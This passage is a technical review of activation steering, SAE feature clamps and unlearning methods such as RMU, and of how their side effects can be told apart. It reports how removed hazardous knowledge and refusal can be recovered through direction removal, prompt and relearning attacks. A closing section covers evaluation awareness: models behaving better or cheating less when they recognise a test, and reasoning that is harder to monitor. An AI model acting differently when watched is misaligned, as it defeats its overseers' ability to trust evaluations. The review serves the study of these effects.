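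Manifold steering avoids the middle of the loop. Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 principal components, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activation along the curve in 50 steps. When they steered from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. With straight-line steering, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went mostly to unrelated words.

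To quantify this, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero when they are identical. Summed along the path, this distance was on average 2.8 times smaller when steering along the first curve than along the straight line. They found similar differences on a grid of words that the model learned from its prompt, and in a small network that predicts video frames.

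They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. The fit ($R^2$) was 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages, the weakest case. The search was limited to 32 of the 64 components, which may have made agreement easier.

Manifold steering requires knowing the right answer for every prompt and the order of the values. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, dropped both requirements. They trained an encoder to place two activations close together when the model's outputs are similar and far apart when the outputs differ, then looked for the shortest path using the encoder's distances. The experimenter only has to list the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays. The table shows how far outputs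 departed from natural ones in both studies. Lower is better, and the values are comparable only within a study.

| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues: straight line | Fitted curve | Oozeer and colleagues: straight line | Fitted curve | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
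| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path was the most natural on the two tasks with few possible answers and the least natural on the other two. But it replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the straight line and the fitted curve changed only the 64 components. Those two methods barely steered the model on the weekday task, where the model's top answer was a weekday at no more than 5 per cent of the points along the path. This weak steering would also explain why the fitted curve was no better than the straight line on that task. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their method to 64 components, none of the 22 encoders they tried steered the model. The learned path's advantage may therefore come from replacing the whole activation, which also discards any other information the activation held about the prompt.

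Neither method is a natural way to remove a concept. The curve leads from one weekday to another, and no point on it represents the absence of a weekday. The straight line and the fitted curve also have the same endpoints, so the curve improves only the intermediate activations and doesn't help an experimenter who needs just the final one. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether concepts such as refusal or sycophancy have a comparable shape.

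### Training the edit to stay close

The constraint can also go into the training of the edit. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, developed LinEAS, which multiplies each coordinate of an activation by one learned number and adds another. It does this at many layers and trains all the numbers together. To make a model less toxic, training adjusts them until the edited activations from toxic sentences have nearly the same distribution as unedited activations from harmless ones. The loss for one coordinate is

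$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\tilde u_i - \tilde v_i)^2,$$

where $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ are the coordinate's values in the two sets, each sorted from lowest to highest.

Using only 32 sentences of each kind, LinEAS cut the share of toxic continuations in Gemma 2 2B from 4.00 to 0.73 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 53.03 to 52.22 per cent. In DeepSeek 7B it cut toxicity from 4.30 to 2.30 per cent and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. Adding the difference of means at every layer of DeepSeek lowered toxicity to 0.07 per cent but also lowered MMLU accuracy to 23.14 per cent, about the level of guessing. The constraint evidently helps keep the model working.

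However, LinEAS's loss compares each coordinate separately. For example, the sets $\{(1, 1), (-1, -1)\}$ and $\{(1, -1), (-1, 1)\}$ have no point in common, but their sorted values match in each coordinate, so the loss is zero. LinEAS can therefore leave abnormal combinations of ordinary values. These are also the hardest abnormalities to detect with Liu and Chen's test of later layers.

Grant and colleagues instead constrain the whole activation. Their counterfactual latent loss applies to DAS edits. For each edit, they take ordinary activations that already have the intended combination of values and average them. Training then penalises the distance between the edited activation $\hat h$ and this average $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$:

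$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}}).$$

They first added the penalty to DAS in a language model with 7 billion parameters. A small weight reduced the earth mover's distance between edited and ordinary activations without reducing the edits' success rate.

The clearest figures come from an artificial task with ten classes, defined by two correlated features and hidden among 16 dimensions of noise. Grant and colleagues compared directions trained only to produce the right answer with directions trained only on a version of the new loss that covers just the relevant dimensions. With the new loss, the earth mover's distance along the two features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 99.7 to 99.9 per cent. The new directions also worked better on classes left out of training, and across runs a smaller distance went with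 better accuracy on those classes. So the new loss can improve an edit as well as make it look more normal, at least in a small network whose true features are known.

An average of ordinary activations is not always a good target, though. The three-unit circuit, for example, doesn't classify the average of class A's activations as class A. When a coefficient is clamped to −20, there are no matching activations to average, because no input produces that value. The loss could only pull the edit towards activations where the coefficient is zero.

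### What a corrected edit can prove

Suppose clamping a feature changes a model's answer, and the change disappears after the activation is corrected. The unusual part of the activation may have caused the change, or the correction may have undone the edit by restoring the feature to its original value. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to run the SAE's encoder on the corrected activation and read the feature's coefficient again. The encoder outputs zero for anything below its threshold, so the projection onto the feature's decoder direction is worth recording too.

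Even if the concept's coefficient is zero, the concept could return through neighbouring features or through the part of the activation that the SAE misses. A separate classifier, trained on ordinary activations to recognise the concept, would help detect this. The experimenter should also list the other features that the correction changed. If the answer depends on one of them, the corrected result reflects that feature's effect.

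Another difficulty is that the GLP corrects one token at a time without using the surrounding text, so it may return an activation that is plausible in some web text but out of place in a question about bats. A clamp usually acts on several tokens, and the GLP corrects each with its own random noise. The concept could therefore come back on one token and stay absent on the next, a mixture that ordinary text might never produce.

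Newer flow-based methods address parts of this problem. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a similar model that also receives a written description of what the activation should express. It partly turns the activation into noise under one description and rebuilds it under another, so a user could in principle ask for the concept to stay absent. It also accounts for the layer and the token's position, but not the preceding text. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) transforms the activations of a whole sequence together, which would let the values at different tokens fit each other. Both methods aim to make the text show a described behaviour, which does not by itself ensure that the activations are natural.

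If the change in the answer survives correction, a hidden pathway could still be responsible. Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance with their loss lowers this risk but doesn't guarantee that such pathways are gone. The risk is worth taking seriously because the edits that relied on Liu and Chen's planted pathways often lay closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes did. Even a small abnormal component left after correction might be enough to activate such a pathway, so the experimenter should apply Liu and Chen's test to the corrected edit too.

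### The missing test on negative clamps

No experiment with GLPs, manifold steering, its label-free successor, LinEAS or the counterfactual latent loss used a negative clamp on an SAE feature. The GLP paper used only positive strengths for its 500 features, and Hinjos and Urcelay's clamps were meant to add a structure. Both sets of edits therefore pushed activations towards something that ordinary inputs can contain, unlike a clamp to −20.

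Farrell and colleagues' biology questions would suit a direct comparison of edits with and without the correction. For each question, in all 24 orders of its options, the experimenter would run the model unedited, with zero ablation, and with a clamp to −20, each with and without the correction. Applying the correction to the unedited model would show what it does by itself. The best measure would be the log-odds of the right answer. Testing several noise levels, with several random draws at each, would show how stable the result is.

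This would require a GLP for gemma-2b-it, but none of the GLPs in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* took more than 5.6 days to train on a single GPU. Using Llama 8B would be quicker because it already has a GLP and an SAE, but the experimenter would first have to find biology features that have the same effect when clamped.

On the question about antibiotic resistance, zero ablation left the answer at A and the clamp changed it to C. The corrected runs could turn out in several ways:

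| Concept after correcting the clamp | Answer with corrected clamp | Answer with corrected zero ablation | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A | A | The correction undid the edit, so try less noise |
| Absent | A | A | The clamp's effect depended on the unusual part of the activation |
| Absent | C | C | The correction changed other features that the answer depends on |
| Absent | C | A | The clamp removed something that zero ablation leaves, or inserted another feature |

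The second row needs one more control. The correction makes the activation more typical, but it also shortens the push, and a shorter push might have left the answer at A anyway. If the corrected activation has the same projection onto the feature's direction as a plain clamp to −8, the experimenter should run that plain clamp too. Plain clamps hardly changed the answer until about −10, so a return to A at −8 would not show that typicality mattered.

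## Interpreting the removal and its side effects

An edit that takes away a correct answer may have removed the information or only stopped the model from using it. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that their clamps leave the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still in the model, which can use it again once the clamp is off. While the clamp is on, the activations may or may not still carry the information. Methods that retrain the model, such as RMU, might also remove it from the weights.

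### Four explanations for a lost answer

The table lists four explanations for a wrong answer under a clamp, and what three tests should find in each case.

| Explanation | Asking in other formats | A probe on later layers | Undoing the push a few layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is gone | The model is wrong or guesses | Finds nothing | The answer stays wrong |
| The information is present but later layers do not read it | The model is wrong in most formats | Finds the right answer | The right answer returns |
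| The edit pushes the output to another answer | The model is right when that answer is unavailable | Finds the right answer | The right answer returns |
| The edit disrupts later computation | The model is incoherent, or wrong on unrelated questions too | Finds the answer at first, then loses it | The right answer returns only if the undoing comes early enough |

Missing information can hardly explain why the clamp on feature 9163 changed the answer when zero ablation did not. Both edits discard the feature's original coefficient on each active token. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, the same coefficient that inactive tokens have. The clamp replaces it with −20 and leaves inactive tokens at zero, so later layers could still distinguish the tokens where the feature had been active. The clamp therefore removes less information than zero ablation, unless the SAE misses exactly 20 units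 of the concept on every active token. Any further effect must come from how later layers respond to the coefficient of −20.

Changing the question format is the easiest test. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* suppressed a single French feature in Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU score were unaffected. A test of French output alone would have suggested that the model had lost the language. For feature 9163, one could ask the model to explain antibiotic resistance in its own words, or to judge whether the correct option is true. One could also replace option C with a different wrong answer. If the model then returned to A, the clamp had been pushing it towards the original option C in particular.

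A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the correct option, from a model's activations. A probe trained on ordinary activations may fail on clamped ones only because they differ from its training data. Training it on clamped activations avoids this, but the probe may then use information that the model never uses, or learn a shortcut such as picking the longest option. It helps to train both kinds and test them on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

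The experimenter can clamp feature 9163 to −20 at layer 9, then undo the push a few layers later by adding back $20d$, or less if the push has shrunk by then. If the answer returns to A, the layers in between must have preserved the information needed to produce it.

### How RMU hides knowledge

The best-known result from undoing a push concerns RMU. For each token $t$ of hazardous text, RMU's training reduces

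$$\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction of length one, fixed before training, and $c$ is a large number.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, with a version that RMU had trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The RMU model answered hazardous prompts with gibberish. From layer 8 onwards, its activations at the last token of these prompts had unusually large norms and were very different from the original model's. RMU had in effect taught the model to recognise hazardous text and add a large, meaningless vector to the residual stream.

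To find the added vector, they averaged each model's activations on hazardous prompts and subtracted one average from the other. They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity, then removed both directions from every intermediate activation of the RMU model. The model became mostly coherent again and recovered about 71 per cent of the lost accuracy on the biology questions and 45 per cent on the cybersecurity ones. For example, if RMU had lowered a score from 60 to 30 per cent, a 71 per cent recovery would raise it to about 51 per cent.

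Removing the two directions sometimes restored the RMU model's fluency without restoring its knowledge. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model produced little but line breaks. With the directions removed, the RMU model replied in good English that no such mutation was known.

The recovered knowledge almost certainly came from the RMU model itself. Arditi and Chughtai needed the original model to find the two directions, but two fixed vectors cannot hold the answers to hundreds of questions, and projecting them out only removes part of the activation.

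Normalisation may help explain how so much information survived. Transformer layers usually rescale their input to a standard size before using it. Suppose the informative part of an activation has length 20 and the added vector has length 200, at a right angle to it. The total length is $\sqrt{20^2 + 200^2} \approx 201$, so after rescaling, the informative part has only a tenth of its usual strength. It is still present, but later layers may no longer respond to it. A clamp to −500 could hide information in the same way.

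Removing the vector did not restore all the lost accuracy, which Arditi and Chughtai regard as evidence of a deeper change. In the implementation they studied, training changes only what MLP neurons write to the residual stream, not what activates them. Neurons that used to contribute to answers about biology may now write the meaningless vector instead, so their old contribution would still be missing after that vector is removed. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

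Two later papers explain why RMU is more drastic than necessary and easy to reverse. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) defines "gone" precisely as the activations being statistically independent of the next token. RMU aims for an extreme case of this by moving the activations of all hazardous tokens to one point. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), RMU's training mostly acts along the directions in which activations vary most, and changes there are easy to undo. The paper's variant focuses on the directions in which they vary least. That may make the forgetting last longer, but a push in those directions also increases the Mahalanobis distance fastest.

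RMU does much better when the tester can change only the prompt. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight unlearning methods in three model families and found that RMU was robust but ELM was not. With ELM, adding Hindi filler text to the prompt brought accuracy back to 57.3 per cent. The paper also found that the models' written answers largely agreed with the scores behind them, so the answer format was generally not concealing knowledge. RMU therefore looks like genuine removal if testers only vary the prompt, although tests that edit activations make it look like masking.

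Some masking could be refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a direction that controls refusal in models trained with six unlearning methods. It found a clean direction for only one method. Removing that direction cut the refusal rate from 98 per cent to zero.

### Recovery tests that supply the answer

A recovery test can also put knowledge back into a model instead of revealing what the model kept. *Representational Inertia* (2026) replaced activations in several unlearned models with those of the original model, and the forgotten knowledge returned in all of them. But the original model's activations may already contain the answer, in which case the unlearned model only has to pass it on. The paper therefore also tested a direction computed from the unlearned model alone. Using this direction recovered part of the lost accuracy, which is better evidence that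 the model had kept some of the knowledge.

Relearning tests train the unlearned model a little more and measure how quickly its old answers return. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that a small amount of loosely related text could be enough to bring them back. For instance, training on public medical articles led an unlearned model to produce harmful knowledge again. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some evaluations give the model substantial new information. Medical articles might teach it some of the tested material, or facts from which it can work out the rest.

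Training on unrelated text avoids most of this problem, and *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* includes such a test. Another useful control is to train a similar model that never had the knowledge in the same way. If that model improves as much, the training supplied the answers.

Relearning is less informative when the edit is a clamp, because the weights still contain the knowledge. An experimenter could fine-tune the model with the clamp on, but success would be ambiguous, because fine-tuning might have opened another route to the old knowledge or only trained the model to compensate for the clamp.

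### Three sources of side effects

An edit that removes one ability usually changes others. There are three possible causes, but researchers often assume just one, that the feature serves several purposes.

The model may use the feature for both abilities. On web text, feature 9163 is active on passages about adaptation, survival and advantages, so the model might also use it to predict text about competing companies. If so, worse predictions on such text after removal would reflect the feature's normal role in the model.

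The feature's direction $d$ may overlap with the directions of other features. If another direction has a cosine of 0.3 with $d$, moving feature 9163 from 10.88 to −20 also lowers the activation's component along the other feature's direction by about 9.3 units, compared with 3.3 for zero ablation. This side effect comes from the overlap between the directions, and can occur even if the model doesn't use the two features together.

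Or the edit may be so large that it disrupts later layers regardless of its direction. In that case, we can learn almost nothing about the feature from the side effects.

Controls can help to tell these causes apart:

- If the model uses the feature for both abilities, a small edit such as zero ablation, or a swap of the feature's value between matched prompts, should harm both. The harm should be concentrated on text where the feature is normally active.
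- If overlap is the cause, editing the overlapping feature alone should reproduce the side effect, and moving that feature back after the clamp should reduce it.
- If size is the cause, equal-norm edits in unrelated directions should do similar damage.

Correcting the edited activation, for example with the diffusion method, gives further evidence about why the model lost fluency. If fluency returns but the removed feature does not, the unusual activation probably caused the loss, rather than the removal of the feature.

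*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) shows that the direction of a large push can determine its side effects. It replaced RMU's random target with a vector associated with truthfulness in two 7-billion-parameter models. Both models still unlearned the hazardous material, and their scores improved on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The improvement came from the direction in which the method pushed the activations, since forgetting biology does not make a model more truthful.

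### The cost of steering refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) provide one of the clearest measurements of side effects in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, to refuse more harmful requests. They looked at which SAE features were active while it refused one such request, tested them, and chose feature 22373, which they clamped to 10 or 12. Clamping a feature to a positive value doesn't remove it, but the problem of attributing side effects is the same.

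The table compares the clamps with an ordinary safety instruction in the prompt. The refusal figures are for WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. The attacks are conversations that work up to a harmful request over several turns.

| Change to the model | Unsafe requests refused (%) | Safe requests refused (%) | Successful attacks (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
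| None | 58.33 | 6.03 | 55.92 | 68.80 | 82.50 |
| Safety instruction | 69.50 | 18.10 | 29.36 | 68.00 | 83.50 |
| Clamp to 10 | 90.65 | 40.63 | 42.74 | 58.62 | 69.98 |
| Clamp to 12 | 96.02 | 68.36 | 32.58 | 35.98 | 35.56 |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on any of the benchmarks, so refusals do not explain the model's lower scores. They suggest that refusal features may be entangled with the model's general abilities.

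Their other results point more towards the edit itself as the cause of the losses. When they steered a feature for Western philosophy instead, the benchmark scores could fall even further. The steered model's output included the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Philosophy has no obvious connection with refusal or school mathematics, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering. The control is not fully independent, because they found the philosophy feature in the same refusal as feature 22373. Comparing the two features at clamps that move the activation equally far would also be more informative.

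The safety instruction protected against multi-turn attacks slightly better than the clamp to 12 did, and it lowered MMLU by less than one point, while the clamp lowered it by almost 33. So resisting these attacks evidently does not require losing half of the model's MMLU score. The two changes are not equivalent, though, because the instruction caused fewer refusals of single requests than the clamp did.

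The damage also grew much faster than the clamp value. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 roughly tripled the loss on MMLU and nearly quadrupled it on GSM8K. A shared function could produce a threshold like this, but so could an activation leaving the region that later layers handle well.

Under steering, the model chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other, much as gemma-2b-it came to favour "A" after RMU. A preference for one letter lowers a multiple-choice score even if the model knows the answers. This preference can't explain the drop in accuracy on GSM8K, though, where the model has to work out a number.

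O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 59.81 to 79.97 per cent and lowered the MMLU score from 67.95 to 59.09. They note that Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in 2024 when they evaluated feature steering as a way to reduce social bias. They found that steering could produce the intended behaviour but could also harm overall performance, and that a feature's description did not reliably predict the effect of steering it.

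### Choosing vectors by their effects

If some side effects come from the chosen direction, another direction might produce the same concept with fewer of them. Chalnev and colleagues developed SAE-targeted steering to find such directions. They added a steering vector to Gemma 2 2B, had it write a short text, and ran the text through the unsteered model to see which SAE features had become more or less active. This measures the vector's effect on what the model writes. When they steered with the feature for month names, the largest change was in a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 45 per cent of tokens. It rose more than three times as much as any other.

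After measuring 50,000 vectors, they trained a linear map to predict a vector's effects. To target feature $j$, they used

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert},$$

where $M_j$ is the direction that the map associates with an increase in feature $j$, and $b$ is the part of the predicted effects that does not depend on the vector. Subtracting the second term is meant to reduce side effects common to steering in general.

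They compared three methods on nine topics. A language model rated each text for how well it covered the topic and how coherent it was, and the score was the product of the two ratings. Averaged across topics, the best score was 0.360 for targeted steering, 0.217 for mean-difference vectors and 0.129 for the features' decoder directions. On the topic of London, targeted steering reached 0.538 and the decoder direction 0.006. Mean-difference vectors scored slightly higher than targeted steering on Christianity and about the same on conspiracies.

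A model can therefore be made to write about London without becoming incoherent. The comparison does not show that overlap is the cause, because the targeted vector may produce the topic in a different way. It also covers only adding a topic. Removing one would require vectors that reduce a feature's role without increasing anything else, which Chalnev and colleagues did not test.

A low score can misrepresent a side effect of steering. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, used SAE features to make models translate English sentences into a language that the prompt did not name. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards German, 97 per cent of outputs were in German, but their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 18.31, compared with 37.60 when the prompt named the language. Most of the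 steered translations were correct, but the model failed to stop after them and went on to write meaningless text, which lowered the score.

They also asked questions in English and wanted the answers in another language. Among answers in the right language, steering lowered accuracy from 75 to 71 per cent in German, from 62 to 55 in Spanish and from 65 to 58 in Chinese. These differences are weak evidence of harm because the samples are small. Each language had 100 questions, and the prompted figure for Chinese is based on only 20 answers.

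### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a mathematical account of side effects that come from the size of an edit. For each prompt they take two prepared answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. They define preference as the log-odds of the first answer over the second, and utility as the log-odds that the model gives either answer instead of something else.

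They assume that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from normal ones. If $m$ is the steering strength, they write this reliability, or validity, as

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the strength at which the activation is closest to normal, $L$ sets how far it can move before validity falls, and $p$ sets how steeply it falls. Positive and negative strengths have their own values of all three. Preference and utility then follow

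$$(\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta' D(m) + b',$$

where $\alpha$ is the effect of the steering direction on preference and the other letters are constants. Steering changes preference both directly and through validity, but it changes utility only through validity.

For example, let $m_0 = 0$, $L = 100$, $p = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta' = 6$, with the other constants at zero.

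| Strength | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 |

Preference peaks at 10 and then falls, although the steering direction has not changed. By then utility has already halved.

Xu and colleagues tested steering vectors and two kinds of weight change in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three datasets. The curves fit the measurements with an $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings and no lower than 0.83 in any.

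This fit supports the explanation less than it may seem to. Each preference curve has nine adjustable parameters and each utility curve has eight, which is enough to fit many smooth curves with one peak. The formulas also allow separate validity functions for preference and utility, though one function should serve for both if validity is a single property of the activation. The distance from normal activations is assumed rather than measured, so the fit tests only the shape of the curves. A stronger test would measure that distance at each steering strength and use it to predict the loss of utility on prompts left out of the fit.

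Utility is also a narrow measure of harm. If a steered model wrote a third answer that was equally good, its utility would still fall, because both prepared answers would be less likely than before.

### Suppressing signs of test awareness

Safety evaluations now depend on the same kind of inference. Developers want to know how a model will behave in use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would otherwise. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. One response is to find directions associated with it, steer against them, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. The removal matters here only because it is supposed to show how the model acts when nothing suggests a test.

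The model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect this awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As part of the card's alignment assessment, Anthropic analyzed the model's internals to check the assessment's reliability.

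Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested without editing activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

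*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises results from Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator examined the model's internals during audit conversations, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice. This happened in 43 per cent of conversations, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Steering experiments are attractive because readings alone cannot provide that estimate.

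Anthropic tried such steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hua reports in *tim hua s shortform* that SAE features related to evaluations became active more often as post-training went on. Steering along these features, and along differences between prompts that described a scenario as real or fictional, made the model mention tests less often. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, the unofficial summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppressing several such directions made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

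The increase in cooperation with misuse has at least three possible explanations, which match the three causes of side effects. Test awareness may have been restraining the model. The directions may overlap with caution about harmful requests, since many tests consist of such requests. The edit may also have been large enough to weaken refusal in general. It would help to know how large the edit was relative to a typical activation, and what random directions of the same size did. It would also help to steer the model on plainly harmful requests where the readings show no sign of test awareness. If the model cooperated more there too, the effect there could not come from removing awareness.

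The limited effects on deception are just as hard to interpret. Awareness of being tested might make no difference to deception, or steering might have left enough of that awareness in place. A drop in how often the model mentions tests does not show which explanation is right, because steering might suppress only the mentions, just as suppressing the French feature stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it.

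*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* uses a model trained to behave differently under evaluation and splits the usual steering direction into two parts, one for recognising the situation and one for choosing the action. Steering along the action part could change what the model does even if its recognition of the test stayed the same, so the result would be weak evidence of how an unaware model behaves.

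The best way to validate the method is to test it on a model whose deployed behaviour is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints, which label the kinds of data a program handles, during evaluation but not in deployment. Applying a steering vector during evaluation then made the model act as if it were deployed. Because the experimenters had chosen the deployed behaviour, they could check that steering produced it. This shows that the method can work, at least when training has created a clear difference between the two settings. Developers have no known deployed behaviour to check against when a model's evaluation awareness arose without deliberate training.

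Changing the prompt allows a comparison without an artificial activation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The experiment was quick and tentative, and the line may have worked as an instruction to behave well, but the result suggests that awareness can restrain Fable 5.2. If steering against awareness in the same environment raised cheating and steering in random directions did not, the two results would support each other.

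Such a steering result is most useful as a warning. If suppressing test awareness makes a model behave worse, and the controls do not, developers have good reason to distrust its ordinary test results. If nothing changes, they know only that one edit at one strength revealed no problem, not that the model behaves the same when it is unaware of a test.

### What a report of a removal should state

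For the clamp on feature 9163, a reader would need the following:

- The edit itself: a clamp to −20 in layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, on tokens where the feature is active. The report should compare the size of the edit with the length of a typical activation and the normal range along the feature's direction.
- The result of zero ablation beside that of the clamp, as log-odds.
- The answer chosen in each of the 24 orders, and the model's answers when the question offers no options.
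- Whether a probe on later layers still finds the right answer, and whether adding $20d$ back after a few layers restores A.
- For any recovery test, what information the test itself could have supplied.
- Side effects on harmless biology and on the tokens where the clamp acts.
- The same measurements for other directions of equal length.
- A conclusion limited to what these tests support. So far, the clamp is known to change the answer in most orders, but not to remove the information that the model needs to answer correctly.
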